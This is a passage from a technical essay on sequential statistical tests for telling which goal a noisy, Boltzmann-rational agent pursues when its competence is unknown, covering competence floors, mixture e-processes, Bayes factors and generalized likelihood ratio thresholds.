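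average number of picks ≥ log(1/α) / separation

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves this bound for practically any pair of hypotheses. The bound applies to every test that has uniform error control and is certain to reject eventually when the null hypothesis is false. The paper also gives conditions under which a test comes arbitrarily close to the bound as α shrinks. At α = 5% the formula is only an approximation, and real tests usually need somewhat more picks, because Q isn't known in advance and the evidence usually overshoots the threshold. The proof assumes that picks are independent and follow the same distribution throughout.

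### How many picks the three-box example needs

Suppose the agent wants B and the tester is testing G. Every A-seeker with β ≥ 0 picks A at least a third of the time, but a B-seeker picks A less often than that. The A-seeker most like the B-seeker is therefore the random agent, which picks A least often. The random agent can represent the whole null hypothesis here, which makes the test much simpler. The separation is then log 3 minus the entropy of the agent's choices. The last column below shows the minimum for a tester who knows β and knows that it would be the same under either goal.

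| P(B) | β | Separation from G | Picks needed at α = 5% | Picks needed if β is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 0.704 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.148 | 20 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.0097 | 308 | 104 |

Not knowing the agent's competence roughly triples the number of picks needed. The test needs three picks even from a perfect B-seeker, because a random agent would pick B twice in a row one time in nine, which is too often for a 5% test.

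Weakness in the agent increases the number of picks needed much more. For small β the separation is about β²/9, so halving β quadruples the number of picks. At β = 0.01 a test needs some 270,000. Agrawal and colleagues show that agents very close to random require even more than this scaling suggests. If α stays fixed while the alternatives approach the null hypothesis, the required number eventually grows as 1/separation multiplied by log log(1/separation). The log log factor increases very slowly, from 1.5 at a separation of 0.01 to 2.4 at 0.00001.

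If a tester watches a hundred picks and does not reject G, that is some evidence against the agent being a strong B-seeker, but almost none against its being a weak one.

The table also depends on excluding negative β. If the tester allowed negative β, the closest rival to a B-seeker with P(B) = 0.6 would be an agent that avoids A and picks B and C 40% of the time each. The separation would fall to 0.105, and the test would need 29 picks instead of 20.

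### Setting a competence floor

The tester can speed up the test by excluding the random agent, which is the closest rival. This requires a competence floor, a minimum competence below which the tester does not claim to tell goals apart. Suppose the tester counts an agent as an A-seeker only if it picks A at least half the time. For a B-seeker with P(B) = 0.6, the closest rival then picks A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each. The separation doubles from 0.148 to 0.297, and the number of picks needed falls from 20 to 10. A choice probability is a better way to state the floor than a minimum β, which has no definite meaning until the tester fixes the scale of the values.

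Mathematicians often assume such a gap. *Asymptotics of Sequential Composite Hypothesis Testing under Probabilistic Constraints* (Pan, Li and Tan, 2021) studies tests of a single distribution against a family. There too, the smallest divergence determines how quickly the errors can shrink, and the paper assumes it is greater than zero. Two goal hypotheses that both contain the random agent don't meet that condition, because the smallest divergence between them is zero.

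Independent evidence of skill could justify a floor, for instance if the agent reliably gets what it wants on tasks where its goal is not in doubt. Like calibration, this assumes that competence carries over from one goal to another. A tester can also set the floor by definition. If "pursues A" means picking A at least half the time, then an agent that picks it 35% of the time is not pursuing A, and rejecting G is correct. This is defensible, but the test then rejects only "the agent wants A and is reasonably good at getting it", which is a weaker conclusion than rejecting "the agent wants A". Poor performance at G does not justify a floor, because it would also be expected if the agent wanted something else.

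If the floor is wrong, uniform error control fails for the agents below it. With the floor at 50%, a simple test rejects G once B leads A by five picks. An A-seeker at the floor picks A twice as often as B, so the chance that B ever gains a five-pick lead is (1/2)^5, or 3.1%, and it is lower for better A-seekers. But for an A-seeker below the floor that picks A 40% of the time and the other boxes 30% each, the chance of wrongly rejecting G is (3/4)^5, or 24%. Without a floor, no required lead would be large enough, because the chance that B eventually reaches any given lead is close to 1 for an A-seeker that picks almost at random.

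A floor can also make a test look more informative than it is. For the weak B-seeker with P(B) = 0.4, the floor cuts the minimum from 308 picks to 33, fewer than the 104 that a tester who knew β would need. Most of this evidence shows that the agent is too erratic to be an A-seeker above the floor, not whether it seeks A or B. The most efficient test would also reject G for a completely random agent, after about 53 picks. To avoid mistaking clumsiness for a different goal, a tester can apply the same floor to H and check whether the picks rule out that version of H too.

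### Choosing what to offer the agent

A tester who controls which menu of options the agent faces can do better than wait. The tester can calculate each menu's separation, which is already a minimum over β, and offer the menu with the largest separation. This max-min rule can lead to a very different choice than comparing menus at one assumed β.

Suppose there are two more boxes, D and E. Box D is worth 5 under G and 1 under H, and box E is worth nothing under either goal. The agent pursues H with β = 1.

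| Menu | Values under G | Values under H | Picks needed if β = 1 for both goals | Picks needed if G allows every β ≥ 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 6.5 | 27 |
| D and E | 5 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 3.9 | no number is enough |

A tester who assumes β = 1 would choose the second menu, because an agent with goal G would then almost never pick E, whereas this agent picks it 27% of the time. But an agent with goal G and β = 0.2 would also pick E 27% of the time, so when β is unknown, this menu alone can't separate the goals. Both goals rank D and E the same way and differ only in how strongly they prefer D, and a change in competence can have the same effect on choices. On the first menu the goals rank the options in opposite orders, and no β ≥ 0 can make an A-seeker choose B more often than A.

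The number of options matters too, and the best number depends on how competent the agent is. With twenty boxes, where each goal values only one, a single pick is enough to identify a perfect B-seeker, since a random agent would pick B only one time in twenty. But at β = 0.3 the same twenty boxes require about 1,170 picks, compared with 270 for a menu of just A and B, because a weak agent spends most of its picks on boxes that neither goal values. The tester doesn't know β under H either, so it makes sense to choose the menu for the weakest H-agent that is important to detect.

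### Why mistakes can help

An optimal agent is the best one to test in the three-box example, but not in general. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that noisy or biased behavior can reveal more about a reward than optimal behavior does, as long as the observer models the noise or bias correctly.

Their proof for Boltzmann agents uses two actions, one worth some positive amount θ and the other worth nothing. A perfect agent always takes the first action, so its behavior reveals nothing about the size of θ. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so an observer who knows both that probability and β can work out θ. If the observer doesn't know β, they can work out only the product βθ, and the advantage over observing a perfect agent disappears, as it did on the menu of D and E.

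Even when β is unknown, an agent's mistakes can help separate two goals that rank the lesser options differently. Suppose that one goal values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the other swaps the values of B and C. Perfect agents with either goal always pick A, and random agents pick all three equally often, so no test can separate the goals in either case. But an agent with the first goal and β = 3 picks A 56% of the time, B 41% and C 3%. An agent with the second goal would pick C at least as often as B at every β ≥ 0. The closest match among these agents is again the random one, with a separation of 0.309, so about ten picks are enough to tell the goals apart.

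Chan and colleagues also tested the idea in simulations. In small random environments with 64 possible rewards, they compared a perfect agent with eight kinds of imperfect agents, including noisy, shortsighted and overoptimistic ones. With 30-step records of behavior, every imperfect kind except the one modeled on loss aversion was more informative about the reward than the perfect agent at some level of imperfection.

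In a driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others, and an observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. The observer knew exactly how many steps ahead the driver planned. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough, and this removed half of the observer's uncertainty.

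An observer often needs to know what kind of bias an agent has. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased agents as Boltzmann agents with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial beliefs. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount often did better. This suggests that leaving the competence parameter open in a goal test is most useful when the tester has assumed the right kind of bias.

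## Does averaging over competence levels keep false rejections under control?

A tester who doesn't know β can average over it instead of guessing. Averaging under the alternative hypothesis slows the test somewhat but keeps the 5% limit on false rejections. If the tester also averages under the null hypothesis, the false rejection rate can exceed 5% for some values of β.

### Averaging in the alternative

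Take a simple null hypothesis first: the agent picks boxes at random. The alternative is goal H with unknown β. Before seeing any picks, the tester lists some competence levels for the B-seeker and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If L1 is the likelihood ratio of a B-seeker at the first level to the random agent, L2 the ratio at the second level, and so on, then the mixture likelihood ratio is

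M = w1 × L1 + w2 × L2 + ... + wK × LK

Under the null hypothesis, each L has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so M's expected value is at most w1 + w2 + ... + wK = 1. This makes M an e-process, so by Ville's inequality the tester can reject the null hypothesis when M reaches 20. For a continuous range of β, an integral replaces the sum and the proof is the same.

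In gambling terms, the tester splits a stake of 1 among several accounts and bets each one as if the agent were a B-seeker with a particular level of competence. The weights are the shares of the stake given to each account. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the weights need not reflect how common each level is or how strongly anyone believes in it. Bad weights slow the test down but can't make it invalid, as long as the tester fixes them in advance.

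On the twenty picks from earlier (A 3 times, B 14 times, C 3 times), the accounts end up as follows.

| β of the B-seeker | Likelihood ratio to the random agent |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 21.9 |
| 1 | 140 |
| 2 | 178 |
| 5 | 0.00025 |

With equal weights, the mixture is 85, well past the threshold. A tester who had guessed β = 5 would have concluded that the record strongly favors the random agent, because such a skilled B-seeker would almost never miss B six times in twenty. The mixture loses only the quarter of its stake placed on β = 5.

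Ville used mixtures in 1939, the same year he published his inequality. Abraham Wald introduced them into sequential testing in the 1940s, calling them weight functions. Around 1970, Herbert Robbins and his coauthors used them to build tests that never accept the null hypothesis and are certain to reject it eventually if it is false.

### The Krichevsky–Trofimov weights

A short list of levels is arbitrary, so a tester may prefer to spread the weight over every possible competence. For goal H, the tester can describe competence by p, the probability that the agent picks B, with A and C sharing the rest equally. The Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture, which comes from data compression, gives p a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so values of p near 0 and 1 get somewhat more weight than values near 1/2.

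The integral works out to a simple rule for predicting each pick:

P(next pick is B) = (number of Bs so far + 1/2) / (number of picks so far + 1)

The predicted probability of B starts at 1/2, then rises to 3/4 after one B and 5/6 after two. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole record, and for the twenty picks its natural logarithm is −18.11. For the random agent, it is 20 × log(1/3) = −21.97. The difference is 3.86, so the record's probability under the mixture is e^3.86, or about 47, times its probability under the random agent.

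The best-fitting B-seeker, who picks B exactly 70% of the time, would have given a ratio of 270. The tester can't know that rate in advance, and averaging over competence levels instead makes the ratio 5.7 times smaller. With these weights, the reduction can never exceed a factor of 2√n after n picks, which is 8.9 here. Evidence grows exponentially when the null hypothesis is false, so a reduction of this size delays rejection only slightly.

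There is also a theoretical reason to choose weights of this type, which statisticians call Jeffreys' prior. Ramdas and colleagues report that, for a broad class of models with a simple null hypothesis, these weights come close to minimizing the worst-case loss of growth from not knowing the parameter.

About 39% of the Beta distribution lies below p = 1/3. An agent with p in that range avoids B, so it doesn't pursue H at any β ≥ 0. This is harmless when the null hypothesis is the random agent, because any distribution can serve as an alternative. It will matter when the null hypothesis contains all A-seekers.

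### Plugging in an estimate

Instead of averaging, the tester can estimate β from the picks so far, use the estimate to predict the next pick, then update it. Wald suggested this in passing in 1947, and Robbins and David Siegmund analyzed it in the 1970s. The product of the predicted probabilities, divided by the likelihood under a simple null hypothesis, is a valid e-process for any method of estimating β that uses only earlier picks. Each estimate is then fixed before the pick it predicts, so the next factor has an expected value of 1 under the null hypothesis, as in an ordinary likelihood ratio.

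Using the best-fitting value so far is dangerous. If an agent starts by picking B three times, the best fit is an agent that always picks B. That fit gives C a probability of zero, so if the next pick is C, the evidence drops to zero and stays there. Albrecht and Stone had to guard against the same problem. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate a little.

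The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule smooths in this way, because it computes the frequency of B after adding half a pick to each count. For goal H, this plug-in method and the mixture are therefore the same. They differ for goals with a second-best option. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 and C is worth 0, and a tester puts half the weight on a random agent and half on a perfect one. On the first pick, the mixture predicts A with probability 2/3 and B and C with probability 1/6 each. No single Boltzmann agent has these probabilities, because any agent with β above 0 picks B more often than C.

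### What averaging costs

M is at least as large as each of its terms, so if the true competence level has weight w, M is smaller than the evidence computed from that level alone by at most a factor of 1/w. If a B-seeker picks B 60% of the time, the log evidence against the random agent grows by 0.148 per pick on average, and a tester who knows p needs roughly twenty picks to reject. Averaging over four equally weighted levels that include the true one lowers the log evidence by at most log 4 = 1.39, which takes about nine more picks to make up.

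If the true competence level isn't on the list, the closest listed level comes to dominate the average. When the true level is p = 0.6 and the list includes 0.5 instead, the growth rate of the evidence falls only from 0.148 to 0.128. But if every listed level is 0.9 or higher, the evidence shrinks on average, and the tester may never detect this B-seeker. Since spreading weight over a wide range of levels loses little evidence, there is little reason to leave out mediocre agents.

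Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2011), in *Nearly Minimax One-Sided Mixture-Based Sequential Tests*, ask which weights are best. They multiply a test's expected number of observations by the divergence of the true distribution from the null, and minimize the worst case of this product. If a tester instead minimized the largest expected number of picks, the weakest agents would determine the whole design, and the test would be needlessly slow for the others.

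For a continuous range of alternatives that stays away from the null, they cite a result that Moshe Pollak proved in 1978. The lowest achievable worst-case cost is

log(1/α) + log √(log(1/α)) + a bounded amount

and any mixture with a positive, continuous density over the range achieves it. The first term is what a tester who knows the alternative would pay, apart from a bounded amount. The middle term is the growing price of not knowing it, and it is only 0.55 at α = 5% and 1.3 at α = one in a million. (It is the √n in the Krichevsky–Trofimov bound again, since n is roughly proportional to log(1/α).) Fellouris and Tartakovsky find a density that also gets the bounded amount right as α shrinks.

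When the list of alternatives is finite, the growing term disappears. *Almost Optimal Sequential Tests of Discrete Composite Hypotheses* (Fellouris and Tartakovsky, 2012) shows that any positive weights bring the expected sample size under each alternative to within a constant of the minimum. The paper applies this to a set of sensors, one of which may be receiving a signal. When signal strengths differed greatly, the worst-case weights performed less evenly than weights proportional to each alternative's divergence from the null. In a goal test, weighting by divergence would mean giving competent B-seekers more weight than barely competent ones.

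They also say that plug-in tests are generally less efficient, because each estimate lags one observation behind, but easier to compute as data arrive. Their theorems assume that the log-likelihood ratio doesn't move in multiples of a fixed step. It does in the three-box example with the same known β under both goals, so the most precise of these results don't apply there directly.

### Averaging in the null as well

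All of this assumed a simple null hypothesis. Goal G is composite, and the symmetrical thing to do is to average over the A-seeker's competence too. The result is a Bayes factor:

average likelihood under H / average likelihood under G

Wald proposed this as a sequential test of composite hypotheses. It is also the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of evidence. Multiplying the prior odds of H against G by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the data.

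The Bayes factor does control an error rate. Imagine that someone draws the A-seeker's β at random according to the null weights, then records the agent's picks. The denominator is the exact probability of a record produced this way, so the Bayes factor is an ordinary likelihood ratio against this two-stage process. By Ville's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. If r1, r2 and so on are the false-rejection rates at the individual levels, that probability is their weighted average, so

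w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + ... + wK × rK ≤ α

If the weighted average of the false-rejection rates is at most α, then the rate r at a level with weight w is at most α/w. With α = 5%, a level with weight 0.5 could have a false-rejection rate as high as 10%. For a level with weight 0.01, the bound is 500%, so it doesn't limit the rate.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, also point out that a Bayes factor has an expected value of 1 under the averaged null hypothesis but generally not under each of the distributions being averaged. Controlling the error rate under every one of these distributions requires a bound on the largest r. Tartakovsky (2024), in *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules*, writes that it is "generally unclear" how to obtain such a bound for Wald's mixture test.

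### A true goal that the Bayes factor rejects

Suppose the tester is nearly sure that an A-seeker would be skilled, and puts weight 0.99 on β = 3 and 0.01 on β = 0.3. Under H, the tester assumes β = 0.5. The agent is actually a clumsy A-seeker with β = 0.3, so G is true and the null hypothesis includes the correct β. Here is a typical run of five picks.

| Pick | Bayes factor, H to G | Ratio of H to the agent's true distribution |
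| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| B | 15.4 | 0.95 |
| A | 5.1 | 0.64 |
| B | 35.3 | 0.97 |

The Bayes factor has passed 20, so the tester rejects G, even though the agent has picked A as often as B and the last column shows that H explains the record no better than the truth does. Almost all of the null weight is on the skilled A-seeker, who would be very unlikely to make these three mistakes. The clumsy A-seeker explains them well, but the tester has discounted this explanation by a factor of 100.

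Calculated over all possible sequences, the probability that the test rejects this agent's true goal is 36% within two picks, 69% within five and 85% within ten. With the fixed guess of β = 3 in the earlier example, the ten-pick figure was 89%, so including the correct β with a small weight hardly helped.

It would help a tester who never stopped. The Bayes factor can't exceed 100 times the number in the last column, and that number tends toward zero as picks accumulate, so the Bayes factor eventually favors G. But a sequential test stops the first time the Bayes factor crosses the rejection threshold, even if later picks would have shifted it back in favor of G.

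The guarantee on the average false-rejection rate holds throughout. An A-seeker with β = 3 has a 1.7% chance of being falsely rejected within ten picks, so the average is 0.99 × 1.7% + 0.01 × 85%, or about 2.5%. If a tester examines many agents and 99% of the A-seekers among them have β = 3, about 2.5% of the A-seekers will be falsely rejected within ten picks, which the tester may find acceptable. Even then, the clumsy 1% of A-seekers account for a third of the false rejections. If there is only one agent and the weights merely express an opinion about its skill, the 2.5% is a poor guide to the risk of misjudging it.

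### Raising the threshold

For a finite list of levels there is a simple repair. The average in the denominator is at least w times the likelihood at any level with weight w, so the Bayes factor is at most 1/w times the likelihood ratio against that level. If the tester raises the threshold to

1 / (α × smallest weight)

the Bayes factor can reach it only when the ratio against every listed level has reached 1/α. This restores uniform error control over the list. In the example, the threshold becomes 2,000.

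How much the higher threshold delays rejection depends on which competence level has the small weight. Suppose the agent is really a B-seeker with β = 0.5. Within the null hypothesis, the clumsy A-seeker best fits its picks. That A-seeker's weight of 0.01 makes the Bayes factor 100 times larger, which offsets the hundredfold increase in the threshold. Rejection takes about 51 picks, the same as for a tester who knows that an A-seeker would have β = 0.3. If the two weights are swapped, the threshold is still 2,000 but the Bayes factor is no longer inflated, and rejection takes about 130 picks. Equal weights avoid this delay, with a threshold of 40 and rejection after about 51 picks.

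A finer list makes matters worse. With a thousand equally weighted levels the threshold is 20,000, and because neighboring levels explain the record almost equally well, the average in the denominator stays close to its largest term. The high threshold then buys nothing. (Dividing by the largest term itself, as universal inference does, needs no weights under the null and is never slower than the repaired Bayes factor.)

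For a continuous range, each individual β has weight zero, so the formula would give an infinite threshold. The tester instead needs a minimum weight for the neighborhood of each level, meaning the levels that give the observed record nearly the same probability. That neighborhood shrinks as picks accumulate, because a longer record distinguishes finer differences in competence, so a threshold based on this argument has to rise with the number of picks.

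If the tester uses Krichevsky–Trofimov weights for P(A) under the null hypothesis, the averaged likelihood after n picks is at least the best-fitting likelihood divided by 2√n. A threshold of 2√n/α therefore keeps the false-rejection rate below α at every β. At α = 5%, this threshold is 179 after twenty picks and 400 after a hundred. With these weights in both hypotheses, the Bayes factor on the twenty picks is 48, which passes the fixed threshold of 20 but not the threshold of 179 that limits false rejections for A-seekers of every competence.

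### Null weights that need no repair

Some null weights make the ordinary threshold valid at every competence level. Chugg and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, once the tester has chosen weights for the alternative, exactly one set of null weights makes the Bayes factor a valid measure of evidence. The tester therefore can't choose the null weights to reflect beliefs about competence. In general these weights also change with the number of observations, so the resulting sequence of Bayes factors is valid at any one planned sample size but not under optional stopping.

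The three-box example is one of the cases where the same null weights work at every stopping time. All the weight goes on the random agent. This works because an A-seeker with β above 0 picks B less often than the random agent does, even though nobody would hold these weights as a belief about A-seekers. If every prediction under H gives B a probability of at least 1/3, the ratio of H to the random agent has an expected growth factor per pick of exactly 1 when the agent is random and at most 1 for every other A-seeker.

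That condition excludes the part of the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture below p = 1/3. If the tester keeps that part, the test can reject the hypothesis that an agent seeks A even when the agent does so perfectly. Twelve picks of A in a row bring the ratio of the full mixture to the random agent to 20.9, which is enough for rejection. This happens because the run shifts the mixture's weight toward agents that avoid B, and they explain the run better than random choice does. Cutting off the mixture at 1/3 and rescaling the rest prevents this error. On the twenty picks, it also raises the ratio from 47 to about 78, which now counts as evidence against A-seekers of every competence.

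This solution requires the same null agent to be the closest rival to every B-seeker. If a second-best option also has value, the closest rival can depend on how the agent behaves, and then no single competence level can represent the whole goal hypothesis.

### The exception: the sequential t-test

The t-test is one setting where averaging over a nuisance parameter in both hypotheses is exactly valid. For example, a tester might want to know whether a darts player is aiming at a particular vertical line on a wall. Her horizontal misses follow a normal distribution with an unknown spread σ, which measures her execution skill. Under the null hypothesis, the average miss is zero.

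The special prior gives each σ a weight proportional to 1/σ, so the range from 1 to 2 centimeters counts as much as the range from 2 to 4. These weights add up to infinity, so they aren't a probability distribution. The resulting Bayes factor still keeps its false-rejection rate below α at every σ.

Wang and Ramdas (2024) explain why in *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance*, building on work by Tze Leung Lai from 1976. Without a ruler, the tester could record only the side of the first miss and the size and side of every later miss relative to it. A player with twice the spread would produce the same relative misses, so under the null hypothesis their distribution is the same for every σ, and the composite null hypothesis becomes simple. Averaging the original likelihood with the 1/σ weights gives exactly the likelihood of these relative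 misses, so the Bayes factor is an ordinary likelihood ratio.

The guarantee requires the decision to stop to depend only on the relative misses, because the argument doesn't account for information about their absolute size. It also requires the alternative to use proper weights, which add up to 1, over the standardized mean (the average miss divided by σ). Lai used flat weights over the average miss itself. These still give a valid sequential test, but not an e-process, because the expected value is infinite.

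The test also needs more throws when σ is unknown. When the standardized mean is 1, the evidence grows by 0.35 per throw instead of the 0.5 possible with a known σ, so the test needs about 44% more throws. When the standardized mean is 0.5, it needs about 12% more.

β has no such symmetry. The t-test works because stretching all the data turns a player with one σ into a player with another. A comparable operation on the three-box example would be a recoding of the picks that turns every A-seeker with β = 1 into an A-seeker with β = 2. Relabeling the boxes can swap B and C, which changes nothing, or A and B, which turns G into H. Neither changes β.

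More complicated recodings can't turn one competence level into another either. A one-to-one recoding only rearranges the probabilities of the records, so the largest probability stays the same. For an A-seeker, the most probable record of n picks is A every time, with probability P(A)^n, which is different for every β.

The symmetry in the t-test transforms the data, and so it links distributions that differ from each other. Raising β while shrinking the values by the same factor is no substitute, because it leaves the distributions unchanged.

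### Composite hypotheses and dependent data

Tartakovsky extends the optimality results to composite null hypotheses in general, using tests that average only in the alternative. The numerator of the likelihood ratio is a mixture over the parameters or a product of plug-in predictions, and the denominator is the likelihood of the best-fitting distribution in the null hypothesis. Unlike Wald's double average, these tests have known bounds on their largest false-rejection rate. Tartakovsky proves that they are first-order optimal, meaning that the ratio of the expected sample size to the smallest possible one approaches 1 as the permitted error rates approach zero. This guarantee is weaker than staying within a constant of the minimum, and the difference could be noticeable at an error rate of 5%.

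There can be more than two hypotheses, and the observations need not be independent, so an agent's choices can depend on where its earlier choices have led it. Each likelihood in the ratio is then the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices, each conditional on everything that came before. The main condition is that the accumulated log-likelihood ratio, divided by a suitable measure of elapsed time, converges to a positive limit quickly enough.

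The theory also requires separated hypotheses, so a goal test would again need a competence floor. Agents below the floor would fall into what Tartakovsky calls an indifference zone, where either decision is acceptable.

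## Does maximizing over competence in both hypotheses work?

A tester can give each goal the value of β that fits the record best, instead of guessing β or averaging over it. This prevents the errors that a wrong guess causes, but a threshold of 20 no longer limits false rejections to 5%. A higher threshold restores the limit, and in the three-box example it needn't be much higher if the tester sets the maximum number of picks in advance.

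### The generalized likelihood ratio

The generalized likelihood ratio, or GLR, is

GLR = (largest likelihood of the record under H, over all β ≥ 0) / (largest likelihood under G, over all β ≥ 0)

For the twenty picks from earlier (A 3 times, B 14 times, C 3 times), the best-fitting B-seeker picks B 70% of the time and each other box 15%, so the likelihood of the record is 0.7^14 × 0.15^6. Under G, the random agent fits best, and the likelihood is (1/3)^20. The GLR is the first likelihood divided by the second, or about 269. The test of H uses the inverse, about 1/269.

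The GLR handles clumsy agents much better than the Bayes factor with lopsided weights did. The picks A, C, B, A, B raised that Bayes factor to 35, although the agent was a clumsy A-seeker. The GLR for the same five picks is exactly 1, because A and B occur equally often and the GLR uses the best-fitting β for each goal.

If an agent picks C every time, the GLR is also 1, since the random agent is the best fit under both goals. Tartakovsky defines the GLR with a numerator maximized over every hypothesis under consideration, not just H. If the candidates include a goal under which only C has value, this version can reject both G and H.

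### Finding the best-fitting β

For single choices among options with known values, the best β is easy to find. The log-likelihood of a record under a goal is

β × (total value obtained) − sum over picks of log(sum over options of e^(β × value))

The second term depends on which options the agent had but not on which it chose. So the agent's actions matter only through the total value, the same number that Guo and Gmytrasiewicz tracked in their Bayesian update.

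The slope of this function in β is the total value the agent obtained minus the total an agent with that β would obtain on average. As β rises, the expected total rises, so the slope falls and the function is concave, with a single peak. The best β is the one whose expected total matches the observed total. If the agent did no better than the average for random choice, the best β is 0. If it took the best option every time, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, and its limit is used as the maximum.

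Under H, the twenty picks total 14. A B-seeker averages 14 when e^β / (e^β + 2) = 0.7, so β = 1.54. Under G, the picks total 3, less than the 6.7 a random agent would average, so β = 0.

Suppose instead that the null hypothesis is a goal under which A is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 and C is worth nothing. The agent's choices are now worth 15.6 in total, which corresponds to β = 0.86. An agent with that β picks A 43% of the time, B 39% and C 18%. These rates match the observed total value but not the observed counts, since the agent picked B 70% of the time. The GLR of H to this goal is about 83, less than a third of the GLR against G, because B is worth almost as much as A under this goal, which partly explains why the agent picked B so often.

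Planning over several steps can break this simple structure. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.8 or go on to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and it accounts for the mistakes it might make there. Going on is worth 0.5 to an agent that will then choose at random and nearly 1 to a very competent one, so the value of going on depends on β. The probability of going on is 50% at β = 0, falls to 47.7% around β = 0.7, returns to 50% at β = 1.4 and reaches 61% at β = 3.

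If a tester sees only the first choice and the agent goes on 11 times out of 20, the log-likelihood has one peak at β = 0 and a higher one near β = 2.1. A search that starts at 0 and climbs will stop at the lower peak, so the tester has to try many values of β and recompute the agent's plan for each.

### Why a threshold of 20 is too low

Three Bs in a row already give a GLR of 27, because the best-fitting B-seeker always picks B and the best-fitting A-seeker picks at random. A random agent starts this way 3.7% of the time, which leaves little of the allowed error rate for later false rejections. The random agent belongs to G, so uniform error control has to cover it. An exact count over all sequences gives the following rates.

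| Pick | Bs that newly bring the GLR to 20 | Chance that the random agent has been rejected by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3.7% |
| 6 | 5 of 6 | 4.5% |
| 9 | 7 of 9 | 4.8% |
| 11 | 8 of 11 | 5.02% |
| 20 | none | 5.7% |

(The last increase comes from sequences that cross the threshold at picks 13, 15, 17 and 19.)

Ville's inequality doesn't apply because the numerator is not the probability of the record under any one distribution. The B-seeker is chosen to fit the picks after they are made, so it can differ from one possible record to another. After one pick, the largest likelihoods under H are 1/3 for A, 1 for B and 1/3 for C. These add up to 1.67, whereas the probabilities under a single distribution would add up to 1. The sum over all records is 1.94 for two picks and 2.19 for three.

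With β fixed, the test is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test, which *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) gives for families of this kind. For a B-seeker with β = 1 against the random agent, it rejects when the number of Bs after n picks reaches the line 3.0 + 0.45n. For β = 3, the line is 1.0 + 0.67n. Every β has its own line, and a random agent has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing a given one. But the GLR test rejects when the count crosses any of the lines, so the 5% bound doesn't carry over to it.

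A random agent that keeps picking is certain to be rejected eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its true mean. Kaufmann and Koolen (2018), in *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals*, explain that the log of the ratio between the best-fitting likelihood and the true one keeps returning to values on the order of log log n. Since log log n grows without limit, the log ratio eventually passes any fixed threshold.

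The random agent's false-rejection rate grows very slowly, though. By a rough normal approximation, each doubling of the number of picks after the twentieth adds one to one and a half percentage points. Reaching a rate of one half would take more picks than any tester will ever see. An A-seeker with β clearly above 0 may never be rejected, but for β close enough to 0, the risk over any limited number of picks is about the same as for the random agent. So no fixed threshold controls the error rate uniformly over β when the tester can look an unlimited number of times.

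### A threshold that grows with the square root of n

The Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture, which averages the likelihood of H over all rates of picking B, leads to a valid threshold. The largest likelihood under H is at most 2√n times this mixture. The largest likelihood under G is at least the likelihood at the agent's true β, if the agent is an A-seeker. Therefore

GLR ≤ 2√n × (mixture likelihood under H) / (likelihood under the true A-seeker)

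The last ratio has a fixed distribution in its numerator and the true distribution in its denominator, so Ville's inequality applies to it. Rejecting G when the GLR reaches

2√n / α

therefore keeps false rejections below α at every competence level, however long the tester watches. The Bayes factor with Krichevsky–Trofimov weights needed the same threshold, and its 48 on the twenty picks fell short of 179. The GLR of 269 passes. The null goal with a second-best option, whose GLR was 83, survives.

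The correction delays the decision only slightly when the agent is very competent. A perfect B-seeker reaches a GLR of 81 after four picks, just above the threshold of 80 at that point. For an agent that picks B 60% of the time, the test needs roughly 35 picks on average, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 20.

This proof also gives a better test, which uses the ratio of the mixture under H to the largest likelihood under G. This ratio is valid with the ordinary threshold of 1/α, here 20, and it has already reached that threshold whenever the GLR reaches 2√n/α. The new test therefore never rejects later than the corrected GLR, and often rejects earlier. On the twenty picks, the ratio is 47, which is above the threshold.

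The factor 2√n applies because a B-seeker's behavior depends only on how often it picks B. If the goal in the numerator also has a second-best option, the tester can use a mixture over every way of dividing the picks among the three boxes. The factor is then at most 3n, so the threshold after twenty picks is 1,200.

The threshold needn't grow if the tester considers only a fixed list of K competence levels under H. An equally weighted mixture over those levels is at least 1/K times its largest term, so K/α is a safe threshold for the GLR. With the earlier list of four levels (β = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5), the largest ratio on the twenty picks is 178, which exceeds the threshold of 80.

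Fellouris and Tartakovsky study a weighted version of this test for a simple null hypothesis. In theory and in simulations, it performs essentially the same as a mixture test with the same weights. Maximizing under the alternative therefore has almost no advantage over averaging, so the GLR's benefit comes from maximizing under the null.

### Thresholds that grow more slowly

The law of the iterated logarithm requires the threshold to grow only about as fast as log n, much more slowly than √n. Kaufmann and Koolen prove thresholds with nearly this rate for one-parameter exponential families, a class of distributions that includes Boltzmann choice from a fixed menu. They divide time into periods of geometrically increasing length and build a mixture suited to each period. Because there are only about log n periods up to time n, the price of not knowing when the strongest evidence will occur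 is a power of log n. On the logarithmic scale, their threshold is

3 log(1 + log n) + T(log(1/α))

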